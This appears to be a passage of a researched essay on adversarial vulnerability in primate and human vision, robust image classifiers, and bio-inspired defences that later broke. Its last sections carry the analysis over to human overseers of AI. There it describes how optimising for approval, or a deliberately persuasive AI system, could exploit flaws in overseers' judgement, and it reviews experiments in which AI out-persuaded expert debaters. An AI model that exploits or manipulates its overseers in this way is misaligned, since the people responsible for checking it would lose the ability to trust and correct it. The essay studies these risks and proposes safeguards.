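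They continued this for six days. The effect of the smallest perturbations became 2.7 times as large between the second day and the sixth, as the training data grew from 20,000 samples to 100,000.

Guo and colleagues measured the sensitivity of site $i$ as

$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big],$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the site's response to picture $x$ and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to unaltered pictures. A sensitivity of 1 means that the attack moves the response about as much as switching between ordinary pictures does. The same formula works for a unit in a network, so they could compare the IT sites with units in the last layer before a network's output.

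In an ordinary ResNet-50, perturbations moved the units by more than ten standard deviations on average. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive, as one would expect if primate vision is robust. But the units of two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The comparison also favours the monkey, because Guo and colleagues attacked the networks with full knowledge of their weights and 100 random starts per search, but attacked the monkey only through an imperfect model. They conclude that further experiments on these sites could only confirm the result. The networks' figures are also lower bounds, because even 100 starts can miss the worst perturbation, but they are probably much tighter than the monkey's.

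Small perturbations could also reverse what a site seemed to prefer. One site responded strongly to pressure gauges and weakly to dogs, but a perturbation of ℓ2 length 2.5 was enough to make it respond to a dog as strongly as to a gauge. The average length needed across 17 sites was 4.0 according to Guo and colleagues' figure, but slightly over 2.5 according to their text. At length 10, altered pictures from the least preferred class produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from the most preferred class. Yet the altered pictures usually didn't look like members of the preferred class.

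The sites even reacted to perturbations of length 1, less than the 1.73 needed to turn one black pixel white. In about 138,000 trials, Guo and colleagues asked 50 people whether two briefly shown pictures were identical. At length 1, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Why a sensitive neuron need not mean a mistaken animal

The monkey only had to keep its eyes on a dot, so nobody knows what it thought the altered dog pictures showed. Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why neurons are sensitive when perception seems robust. Either primates are less robust than they seem, or IT as a whole or a later area corrects the errors.

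Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that a system can be robust with fragile neurons or fragile with robust ones. Suppose a later area tells dogs from gauges by adding up the responses of 1,000 sites, and the two classes typically differ by half a standard deviation at each site. The sums then differ by 500 of these standard deviations, and an attacker must shift the sum by 250 to reach the midpoint. Moving one site by 5 shifts the sum by only 5, which doesn't change the classification. Moving every site by 0.25 in the right direction shifts the sum by the full 250, yet the change would hardly show in a recording of any single site. The sensitivity of single sites could therefore overstate or understate how easy the monkey is to fool.

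Lonnqvist and colleagues also infer that IT must spread information about an object's category over many neurons. This inference depends on the monkey not having been fooled, which they say is an assumption.

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, a later paper from the same laboratory as Guo's, describes attacks on about ten sites at a time in three macaques. The perturbations pushed the sites' joint response in a chosen direction by 2.7 standard deviations on average, about two and a half times as far as in unintended directions. The perturbations were nearly invisible, which suggests that many different states of IT may go with the same percept. But these monkeys also just looked at a dot, and ten sites are very few in an area of about 10 million neurons.

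Other experiments do measure choices. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), two macaques looked at a sample picture and then picked the more similar of two others. On half of the trials, a weak current ran through one electrode in the inferior temporal cortex (IT). If activity in IT steers such choices, as the title claims, an image that changed the activity in the right way should steer them too. But the image's effect would have to pass through the eye and the earlier visual areas, which the electrode bypasses.

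Yuan and colleagues fitted a network to 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey, then altered pictures of human faces until the network predicted the response pattern that monkey faces evoke. People saw each picture for at least a second, with no visual mask. With the largest alterations, they called 64% of the human faces monkeys. The attack was more effective than every other method on that task.

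However, the attack needed large changes to succeed half of the time, averaging about 27 steps per pixel value out of 255. That is nearly half the distance from a human face to the closest of 250 monkey faces, so "monkey" may have been a fair description of the changed image. Networks were fooled by changes of only about 1.4 steps. Yuan and colleagues compare squared changes, which makes the networks' threshold over 100 times lower. They caution that this probably exaggerates the difference, because networks are much easier to optimise against.

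No published study seems to have run the experiment that Guo and colleagues proposed, an attack on people's choices that learns from their answers.

### How well a model can stand in for a brain

Such an attack would still need a model of the viewer, and a model that predicts the brain's responses well can still be wrong about which image changes would affect it. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, fitted 14 networks to brain scans of four people who had viewed the same photographs. The networks predicted the scans about equally well, but perturbations of length 5, which people couldn't detect in a pilot test, greatly changed the predictions. Perturbations computed on one model often had little effect on another, so the models can't all be right about where the brain is sensitive. Adversarially trained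 versions were more stable, and their perturbations transferred better between models.

An attack would lose strength even if the attacker had the right kind of model. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* reports a simulation in which units from the attacker's own network stood in for the monkey's neurons. The attacker had to identify those units from their responses to pictures. Even with as many pictures as ImageNet contains, the perturbations were only a fifth as precise as the model predicted. A similar attack on people could therefore fail badly even if people were vulnerable.

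Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork with the fruit fly because they have a model based on the actual wiring of its visual system. *FlyHack* (2026) describes a white-box attack that tries to reverse the direction in which the model registers moving stripes. The attack needed about twice the perturbation required against a comparable artificial network, but about half as much as adding stripes that move the other way. The fly's wiring may therefore offer some protection, but the attack was tested only on a model's motion detection, not on a living fly.

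### Illusions and camouflage

Defenders of human robustness can reply that vision has faced adversaries for far longer than machine learning has existed. A moth that a bird mistakes for bark survives, and its descendants inherit the pattern. Over millions of years, this process has in effect been an attack on predators' eyes, with whether the prey gets eaten as the only feedback. Painters have also spent centuries looking for ways to deceive the eye, and psychologists have collected hundreds of illusions. None of this has produced a tiny change to an ordinary photograph of a cat that makes people see a dog.

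This is evidence about a different kind of attack. A moth's pattern has to work on many trees, in changing light and from many angles, so it resembles a single perturbation that must fool a classifier on every picture. In the model used in the three-macaque experiments, perturbations tailored to each picture had large effects on the targeted sites, but no fixed perturbation had any net effect across pictures. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that illusions are usually special pictures. Before computers, nobody could separately adjust thousands of pixel values in a photograph. The long history of visual deception makes it unlikely that people have weaknesses simple enough for a painter or a moth to exploit, but it is little evidence about perturbations that only a computer could find.

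### Missing or only hidden

Another reply is that an attack nobody can compute may not matter. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it, and people trust these locks because a thief is unlikely to find it. If adversarial examples for human vision were just as hard to find, human vision would be secure in practice.

If attackers can't find the small changes that would fool people, that may be enough for security, at least until attackers have better models. It isn't enough for the argument against the inevitability theorems, because the theorems are about whether adversarial examples exist, and mostly don't address how to find them. Human vision is a counterexample only if, for most photographs, no change of size ε would fool a person. If such changes exist but nobody can find them, photographs may satisfy the theorems' assumptions after all.

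Failed attacks support the stronger claim only to the extent that they would probably have succeeded if people had adversarial examples. Attacks built with ordinary networks were unlikely to succeed even then, since they missed changes of length 30 that people do respond to. Attacks built with adversarially trained networks are better evidence, but Reznik and colleagues found that those networks also place many category boundaries differently from people. So for perturbations as small as those machines typically face, the claim that people have no adversarial examples is plausible but largely untested.

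### A more equal test

An attacker can't read the weights of a brain, but some attacks need only the target's answers. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes two approaches. One changes pixel values individually and estimates the gradient from the changes in the output. The other starts with a large perturbation that changes the label, then moves along the boundary between the two labels to look for a smaller one. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) reports an attack of this type that succeeded against an adversarially trained network as often as a standard white-box attack did.

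Nudging every value is impractical with people. Moving each of 150,528 values up and then down takes about 301,000 trials for a single step. Participants in the study by Reznik and colleagues completed 203 trials in about 20 minutes. At that rate, one step would take about 500 hours, even if people always gave consistent answers.

A more practical experiment would repeat Guo and colleagues' cycle with button presses in place of spikes. The experimenter would fit several adversarially trained networks to one person's answers, compute perturbations on them, show the person the results and refit the networks every day. Collecting 100,000 answers, the number of samples available for the monkey's last model, would take about 164 hours, or eight weeks at 20 hours a week. A button press gives less information than 21 recorded responses, so the experiment might need more answers than that. The perturbations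 should have lengths of about 2.5, 5 and 10, the range in which the preferences of the monkey's sites changed, and viewers should have unlimited time.

The design also needs a control that tests on people have lacked. The experimenter would run the same procedure on networks that return only a label, with some random errors added to imitate human inconsistency. A separate white-box attack would show how vulnerable these networks are. If the procedure found most of the networks' known weaknesses but none in people, that would be evidence that people are less vulnerable. If it also missed the networks' weaknesses, it would be too weak to support any conclusion about people.

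In the final test, the viewer would see 300 new photographs and their altered versions ten times each over several days, for a total of 6,000 trials. The viewer's most frequent answer to each picture would count as its label. If no label changed between a photograph and its altered version, one could be 95% confident that this attack works on at most about 1% of such photographs. The result would still be an upper bound on robustness, as it is for machines.

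Comparing a viewer's answers to the original and altered pictures is enough to test the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues. Showing that the viewer made a mistake requires knowing the correct answer, which other people can supply if the attack is fitted to one person. Suppose the altered picture makes this viewer say "dog" while nearly everyone else, with unlimited time, still says "cat". The picture then presumably still shows a cat, and the viewer is wrong. If everyone says "dog", the picture may now show a dog, and only a question whose answer can be computed could show that everyone was mistaken.

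## Whether human vision shows how to build robust classifiers

If that experiment showed that people are robust, engineers would know that a robust classifier of photographs exists, but they couldn't learn how it works from viewers' button presses. Even without that experiment, researchers have used people's answers as a benchmark for machines, compared the images that people and networks accept as a cat, and copied parts of the eye.

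### A predicted ceiling of 90%

The usual test for robust networks uses CIFAR-10 images and limits changes to each image to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, searches for changes within this limit that make the network misclassify the image, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks the results. Ordinary networks classify about 0% of the images correctly under attack. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record from 71.07% to 73.71% with a network of 366 million weights, trained adversarially on 500 million pictures, most of them synthetic. It was still the strongest of the 18 RobustBench networks in a March 2026 study by Salvatore and colleagues.

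*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones. Its robust CIFAR-10 networks score between 27% and 64%, so the 2024 record holder isn't among them. When a robust and an ordinary network had the same design, the robust one was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet, where the perturbation limit is half as large, the robust networks score between 26% and 64%.

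Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far more computing power could raise the record. They trained networks of eight sizes on 5 to 100 million pictures and fitted a formula to the loss $L$, the error that adversarial training tries to minimise. For a network with $N$ weights and $D$ synthetic training pictures as good as real ones, the formula is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48.$$

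The two fractions shrink towards zero as the network and its training set grow, but the 0.48 remains. A straight line fitted to the trained networks gives robust accuracy as $1.2575-0.7496\,L$, where $L$ is the loss, so a loss of 0.48 corresponds to about 90%. Nobody could get close to 90% by scale alone. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips of the time. That is roughly 700 million times what their record network needed.

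The 90% is less certain than it looks from the formula, because no network at the time scored above about 75% and anything higher is extrapolation. A second formula, which fits more of the training runs, leaves a loss of 0.52, which corresponds to 87% on the same line. With the synthetic pictures that image generators could produce at the time, the remaining loss was about 0.56, or 84%.

### People on the same pictures

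AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to label the attacked versions of these images at their convenience, and then the clean ones. They labelled about 64% of the attacked versions correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean ones. If they also labelled correctly every attacked image that the network did, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%.

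Some of the pictures no longer showed their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if any two of four raters (three people and GPT-4, an AI model that accepts images) labelled it correctly. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid. For 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, and the picture often plainly showed the wrong object. The rest were too muddled to show anything clearly. Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

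This is one of the few results in which unhurried people change their answers under the limit on image changes that machine learning researchers commonly use. After the attack, most of the raters gave about 280 of the 10,000 test pictures the same wrong label as the network did. That doesn't contradict the estimate by Fawzi and colleagues, which concerned changes of a tenth of an image's ℓ2 length, since the attack here allows only about 6% of the length of a mid-grey image. The result is also weak evidence about people in general, because all three raters belonged to the research team and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels are hard to recognise even unaltered.

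The human 90.46% is strikingly close to the predicted ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the match as support for both figures.

 

But the two figures measure different things, because the ceiling is for networks that face a white-box attack, while the people saw perturbations transferred from a network. As Bartoldson and colleagues point out, their figures don't show how people would do under an attack aimed at human vision. If engineers copied human vision exactly in software, an attacker could read the copy's weights, and its score might fall well below 90%.

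### Static that counts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues looked for what networks do differently from human vision. Starting from static, they searched for images that a network would assign to a given class, such as cat, and stopped each search once the network's confidence passed 90%. They ran up to a million searches for each network and class and measured how widely the resulting images were spread.

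Their main measure is the participation ratio. A cloud of images varies by different amounts in different directions. If $\lambda_j$ is its variance along the $j$-th of $D$ perpendicular directions, the ratio is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

A cloud of points that varies equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others has a ratio of $k$. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variance is in one direction. Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class have a ratio of about 10, since a few broad patterns of light and colour account for most of the differences between them.

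| Network's robust accuracy | Participation ratio | What the search produced |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | About 3,060 on average | Static |
| 43.21% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Static |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognisable animals for these two classes |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognisable animals for these three classes |

Across all 18 networks, the ratio clearly falls as robust accuracy rises, though Salvatore and colleagues plot this without giving a correlation coefficient. The most robust networks still average about 250 over the ten classes. A network may also match an image to a description that the image doesn't resemble. In CLIP, which matches pictures to text, the images that the search found for "a photo of a bedroom" were as widely spread as those for a string of random letters, and all of them looked like noise.

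Salvatore and colleagues explain adversarial examples by this spread. If the images that a network classifies as cats fill nearly all the dimensions, some of them must lie close to any image of a dog. In a simplified model, they treat a class as an ellipsoid and calculate its distance from a random image. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance, which falls from about 500 for a class with few dimensions to about 50 for a class with all of them. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, four times what the usual attack allows, so the model explains why the classes are close but not why attackers find adversarial examples even closer.

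### The comparison with photographs

The figures of 3,060 and 10 come from different procedures. A million images of pure static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 without any search, so the network's 3,060 means that the search barely had to change the static before the network was confident. That is a real weakness in the network, but the figure of 10 comes from photographs, which never went through such a search. An ordinary network also labels most cat photographs "cat" with high confidence, so its cat class would score about 10 too if measured on photographs.

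Noisy photographs also belong to the human category, but mild noise changes this measure little. Adding random noise with the same total variance as the photographs would raise their ratio from 10 to only about 40. Noise with ten times that variance would raise it to about 870, more than three times the average for the most robust networks. So the human figure depends on how noisy a picture can get before people stop seeing a cat in it, and on how many noisy pictures one includes.

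The participation ratio drops as robustness rises, but some of that drop may come from robust networks' lower confidence. They are typically only 60% to 70% confident about test photographs that they label correctly, so an image has to be more cat-like than a typical photograph of a cat to reach the 90% threshold. The search has to move further from the static to find such an image, and for the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues, it never found one for "horse". Setting each network's threshold at its usual confidence on photographs would show how much of the drop comes from lower confidence.

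Classes as narrow as people's aren't logically necessary for robustness, although Salvatore and colleagues suggest that no network can become robust without them. Suppose a classifier is robust on photographs to attacks of size ε, and we change its answers only for images farther than ε from every photograph, dividing those images among the ten labels at random. Its robust accuracy stays the same, because an attacker who starts from a photograph can't reach those images, yet each class now covers about a tenth of all static. Narrow classes also don't guarantee robustness. If an ordinary network rejected every image that didn't closely resemble a photograph, its classes would become much narrower, but the usual small attacks would still fool it.

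The measurements may still describe an effect of adversarial training in practice, since nobody had trained these networks to narrow their classes. A separate experiment could test whether narrowing the classes directly would make a network robust.

### Pictures that only the network recognises

An adversarial attack usually makes a small change to an image that alters the network's answer. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) instead describes an attack that makes a change of at least a given ℓ2 length while keeping the answer the same. As the required length grows, the object becomes lost in coloured noise, but the network still gives the original label with close to 100% confidence.

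In a pilot with five people, accuracy was 85% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 8% at the largest change, where people chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. Those last two figures are based on only 12 judgements. Accuracy was 5% with random noise of the same size, so the size of the change is enough to explain why people failed. "Cannot tell" is a reasonable answer to a picture of noise. The result is evidence of a fault in the network, which should have become less confident.

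Adversarial training didn't help. A network with 45% robust accuracy kept its label on every picture, as an undefended one did. This fits the table above, where a similarly robust network still had very wide classes. Borji reports a correlation of about zero between ordinary robustness and resistance to the new attack, but every network failed almost completely, so there was hardly any resistance to correlate with robustness. The safer conclusion is that a network can withstand many small changes and still give confident answers to noise, as the classifier with randomly labelled static does.

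A detector that compared the network's internal features with those of ordinary photographs initially flagged all of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures. When Borji added the detector's score to the quantity that the attack minimised, the detector flagged none of them, and the network's outputs hardly changed.

### Copying the eye

Other researchers have built networks that imitate parts of the visual system. In 2020, Vuyyuru and colleagues tried foveated sampling, which keeps fine detail only near the point of gaze, and Dapello and colleagues put a simulated primary visual cortex in front of a network. A later design inspired by eye movements briefly seemed to match the best adversarially trained networks.

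Human eyes make tiny involuntary jumps, called microsaccades, even when a person stares at one point. The standard explanation is that the jumps keep the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggested that the jumps also make vision more robust, because the brain never has to judge an object from a single fixed array of values. Their network receives each CIFAR-10 image as a stack of four copies, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and each copy gets its own random noise, shift, and change of contrast and colour.

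Fort and Lakshminarayanan added a second idea that doesn't come from biology. An attack that changes the last layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves the middle layers still predicting dog. They therefore combined predictions from many layers. For each label, they used one of the higher scores rather than the highest, so that a single overconfident layer couldn't decide the outcome. They reported about 72% accuracy under AutoAttack without any adversarial training, and about 78% with a little.

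Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the published code and attacked it more carefully. AutoAttack and the standard iterative attack in this table are alternatives, and each of the last three rows adds a step to the row above it:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
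| No attack | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| A standard iterative attack with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, computed on a copy that simply averages the layers' votes | 32.6% |
| Averaging the gradient over many random draws | 27.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |

The figure comes from only 100 test images, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, but not 62%. The voting rule and the random changes had spoiled the gradient, as in the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018. An existing check would have revealed this. The check retrains the last layer so that every image certainly has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack, which succeeded only 60% of the time here.

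Fort found that a bug in the first version of this attack allowed perturbations ten times too large. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't test the versions that combined the design with adversarial training, because they were not public, so the claim of 78% remains unconfirmed.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a network is robust if the perturbations that fool it look meaningful to people. Perturbations that fooled their network often did look meaningful. For example, when a blank image was perturbed to make the network classify it as a cat, the result had the features of a cat. But the network was still fragile, so the proposal is false as a general rule. Perturbations that change people's answers also tend to look like the new object, but for the same reason, that alone doesn't show that human vision is robust. Zhang and colleagues write that arguments from the human visual system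 can help build intuition but are "by no means a trustworthy signal of robustness".

### A filter from the retina

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, copied an earlier stage of vision. Gap junctions are electrical connections between neighbouring cells. In the retina they let current flow from strongly stimulated cells to weakly stimulated ones, which smooths out noise. Yue and colleagues simulated a grid of such cells, one for each pixel, in which the voltage $V_i$ of cell $i$ follows

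$$c\,\frac{dV_i}{dt}=-g_L(V_i-E_L)+\sum_j g\,(V_j-V_i)+I_i .$$

$I_i$ is the current that the pixel's light produces, and the sum is the current from neighbouring cells through junctions of conductance $g$. The remaining term is leakage, which pulls the voltage back to its resting level $E_L$. The researchers ran the simulation for 300 milliseconds per image and passed each cell's largest voltage to an ordinary network. The filter's settings came from biology and stayed fixed during training.

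Under an iterative attack, three networks with this filter kept 44% to 68% accuracy, compared with about 10% for two simpler filters. When Yue and colleagues also trained the three networks on noisy images, their accuracy under attack rose to between 69% and 85%, close to the 89% that an ordinary network scores on clean images. Taken at face value, 85% would far exceed the CIFAR-10 record for accuracy under attack.

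There is reason for caution about these results, though, because a crude one-step attack did more damage than the iterative one on two of the three noise-trained networks. The one-step attack reduced accuracy to 75.7% on one network and 79.4% on the other, compared with 83.1% and 85.0% under the iterative attack. The likely reason is that the networks' gradients are unreliable, as with the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

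Yue and colleagues also found that the filter's advantage disappears if the training gradient passes through it. They link this to the lack of feedback from the cortex to the retina. But an attacker can still try to pass a gradient through the filter. Because the filter mostly smooths the picture, the method that Athalye and colleagues used against other image filters might work on it too, and Yue and colleagues provide a version of the filter with a usable gradient. Until the design withstands attacks of this kind, its scores don't show that gap junctions make a network robust, or that they make human vision robust.

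### What has held up

Zhang and colleagues name three approaches that have survived strong attacks. One is adversarial training. Another computes a guaranteed lower limit on a network's robustness and trains the network to raise it. The third, randomized smoothing, runs the network on many noisy copies of an image, often 1,000, and combines the outputs. This gives a robustness guarantee that holds with high probability. They list "biologically-inspired" visual processing among the earlier ideas that did not work.

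None of the three surviving approaches copies a part of the eye or brain, but adversarial training has made networks more like people. The perturbations that fool these networks change what people see, and for a few classes, fooling the most robust networks now requires something that a person would recognise as a deer or a horse. Work on robust networks has so far given vision scientists better models of human perception, but no defence based on studies of human perception has yet withstood a strong attack.

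## What human vulnerability would imply for human overseers

Developers already use human judgement to train and check AI systems, though they can't yet copy human vision into a machine. A human overseer is a person whose judgement developers use to check, reward or approve what an AI system does. To train a chatbot, developers usually have people compare pairs of answers, train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly with that network. Many plans for keeping more powerful systems safe also make people the final judges, who would approve risky actions, review the system's work or decide between competing arguments about it.

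Training a model for human approval works much like an attack on a classifier. It searches for the outputs that people rate most highly, and it rewards an answer that gets a high rating because of a flaw in their judgement as much as a good answer with the same rating. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

Such a search can find flaws that ordinary testing misses. Suppose, as an illustration, that an overseer wildly overrates one in every million possible answers. A trial with 1,000 typical answers has a 0.1% chance of including one. A training process that tries ten million answers and keeps the highest rated will almost certainly end up with one. Similarly, random noise rarely causes the errors that adversarial perturbations are chosen to cause.

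### Why judgement might fail as classifiers do

Even without an attacker, networks often fail on inputs unlike their training data. People have also learned from a limited range of cases. Most of us have firm views about switching off a machine and about killing an animal, but few have a stable view about deleting a million copies of a program that seems to feel pain. Our answer may depend on the question's wording. If AI changes the world quickly, overseers will face more questions of this kind.

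How serious this vulnerability would be depends on how much of human judgement is sound. Human judgement might fail only in a few rare cases, like well-tested software, or it might be sensible only in a small region of possible situations and close to arbitrary everywhere else. The second case would justify far more distrust of overseers, because almost any strong search would lead to situations outside that region.

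An AI system could mislead people while trying to help. An assistant that looks for the best moral argument may go through thousands, and the most convincing one may be unsound. Other systems might mislead people deliberately, on behalf of someone who gains from it. Attackers have an advantage because it is easy to measure whether people have changed their minds and hard to measure whether they did so for good reasons. A system that learns to imitate or please its overseers would also inherit their weaknesses.

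This argument faces the same circularity that arose with pictures. If an overseer's values are the standard, it is unclear how the overseer could be wrong. One way to avoid this is to compare two verdicts from the same person, as Elsayed and colleagues compared hurried viewers with unhurried ones. If an overseer approves a plan, then withdraws that approval after learning how the AI system obtained it, the first verdict was wrong by the overseer's own standard. But the later verdict isn't necessarily better, since a second persuader may have produced it.

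Human reasoning has worked well in mathematics and physics, far from the conditions in which it evolved, whereas the known adversarial examples for networks lie extremely close to ordinary photographs. People can also notice when their intuition and their explicit reasoning disagree, and slow down. This check fails when both err in the same direction, as they do when people reason towards what they would like to believe. The parallel with networks therefore makes it plausible that human judgement has flaws an optimiser could exploit, but we can't infer from it how common those flaws are or how hard they are to find.

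### What the theorems imply about documents

If the inevitability theorems covered judgement as well as vision, the argument would need no analogy. One of them nearly does. The counting proof of Dai and Gifford works for any list of symbols of fixed length, so it applies to an overseer who sorts documents into "approve" and "reject". For documents of 10,000 characters, their formula gives a limit of

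$$2+1.5\times\sqrt{10{,}000}\;=\;152$$

characters. In any class that contains at most half of all possible documents, changing 152 characters or fewer is enough to move all but about 2.2% of the documents to the other class.

As with images, the theorem covers every possible string, and nearly all strings are gibberish. An overseer who rejects gibberish rejects far more than half of all strings, so the theorem applies only to the "approve" class. It implies that small changes can get most approvable documents rejected, but not that they can get a bad document approved, which is what a safety plan has to prevent. An overseer who rejects anything unclear can satisfy the theorem and never approve anything harmful, though this may mean rejecting a lot of useful work.

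A small change to a text can change the right answer. Adding "not" to "the bridge is safe" takes four characters, including the space, and should reverse the verdict. Limiting the change to 0.01 per pixel value nearly always keeps the right answer fixed for a photograph, but limiting the number of altered characters doesn't do the same for a text. Only experiments on judgement can show whether people's judgement is easy to exploit.

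### An adversary that learns how people choose

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, attacked people's choices rather than their perception. They first fitted a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, to records of how people behaved in a simple task. A second program then practised against this artificial person by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Finally, the program faced real people. The attack was a transferred one, but it came from a model of people performing the same task. They did this for three tasks:

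- In a choice task, people repeatedly picked one of two options, either of which might carry a reward. The program placed the rewards and had to give both options the same number overall. It tried to make people favour one option, and they picked that option about 70% of the time.
- In a task that tests self-control, people had to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw another. The program chose the order of the symbols, and people made nearly a quarter more mistakes.
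- In an investment game, people sent money to a partner, the amount grew on the way, and the partner decided how much to return. The program played the partner. One version tried to earn as much as it could and another tried to leave both players with equal amounts, and both succeeded.

Only the second task has answers that are plainly wrong. In the first, the two options carry the same number of rewards, so someone who favours one hasn't clearly made a mistake. Still, moving people from an even split to 70% is a large shift for a program that can only rearrange rewards.

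All three tasks consist of short, repetitive decisions, so they resemble a rater working through a queue more than a committee reviewing a design. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their model to human choices and then used it to develop their attacks. Researchers haven't yet run roughly this kind of test on people's recognition of ordinary photographs.

### A chatbot against champion debaters

Overseers will often have to judge arguments, and AI systems can now argue very well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader (typically for 14 minutes in the first experiment), and rated the proposal again. The effect of persuasion is the difference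 in final agreement between these people and a comparison group that chatted about something non-political.

The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
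|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The lead in the last row comes from comparing the debaters only with AI in the same experiment. By the same comparison, AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

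Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to the debaters' length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

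Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of *accurate* claims for 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues think this suggests that claims persuade whether or not they are true. That would be a problem for oversight, but 13 groups is a small sample, and a persuader who makes more claims will usually make more accurate ones. An experiment that varied accuracy but kept the number of claims fixed would be a better test.

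In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the neutral chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

The effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people who answered again, typically ten months later, the effect of AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This is reassuring about long-term opinions but less so about oversight, because an overseer's approval can take effect the day it is given.

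### Why persuasion isn't an adversarial example

Persuasion doesn't fit the narrow definition of an adversarial example. A conversation adds thousands of words instead of making a small change, and a political proposal has no correct rating on a scale from 0 to 100. People who learn relevant facts should sometimes change their minds, so a shift in opinion may show that their judgement is working.

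The experiments therefore show that AI can move human judgement further than skilled people can, which is worrying for anyone who relies on that judgement, but they don't show that people ended up with worse opinions. The participants were members of the public, not trained reviewers. AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

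A test closer to the narrow definition would use questions whose answers someone can compute. Suppose a program contains a known error, and reviewers have to decide whether to approve it. The experimenter varies only the explanation that comes with the program. The right verdict is always "reject", so a reviewer who switches to "approve" has made a mistake. Comparing verdicts on sound programs as well would show whether a poor explanation had merely made reviewers more suspicious of everything.

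### More time and smaller questions

The most obvious safeguard is to give overseers more time. Time helps if they use it to check a claim, consult someone else or return to the question after the persuader has gone. It helps much less if they only reread the same argument. People in the persuasion experiments weren't rushed like someone shown a picture for 63 milliseconds, yet AI still changed their views. Even without a persuader, people have reasoned their way into cruelty that their first instinct would have stopped, so overseers should re-examine a conclusion they reached slowly if it contradicts a strong intuition.

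Another safeguard is to divide a question until each part is too simple to contain a trick. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano develops this idea in *Universality and security amplification* for questions that people answer in writing. He defines an attack as a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating honestly. He aims to combine people, or AI systems trained to act like them, into a group that is harder to attack than any member, which he calls "security amplification".

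Christiano measures the complexity of a question $Q$ by how rarely it would come up if someone drew questions at random:

$$k(Q)=-\log \mu(Q),$$

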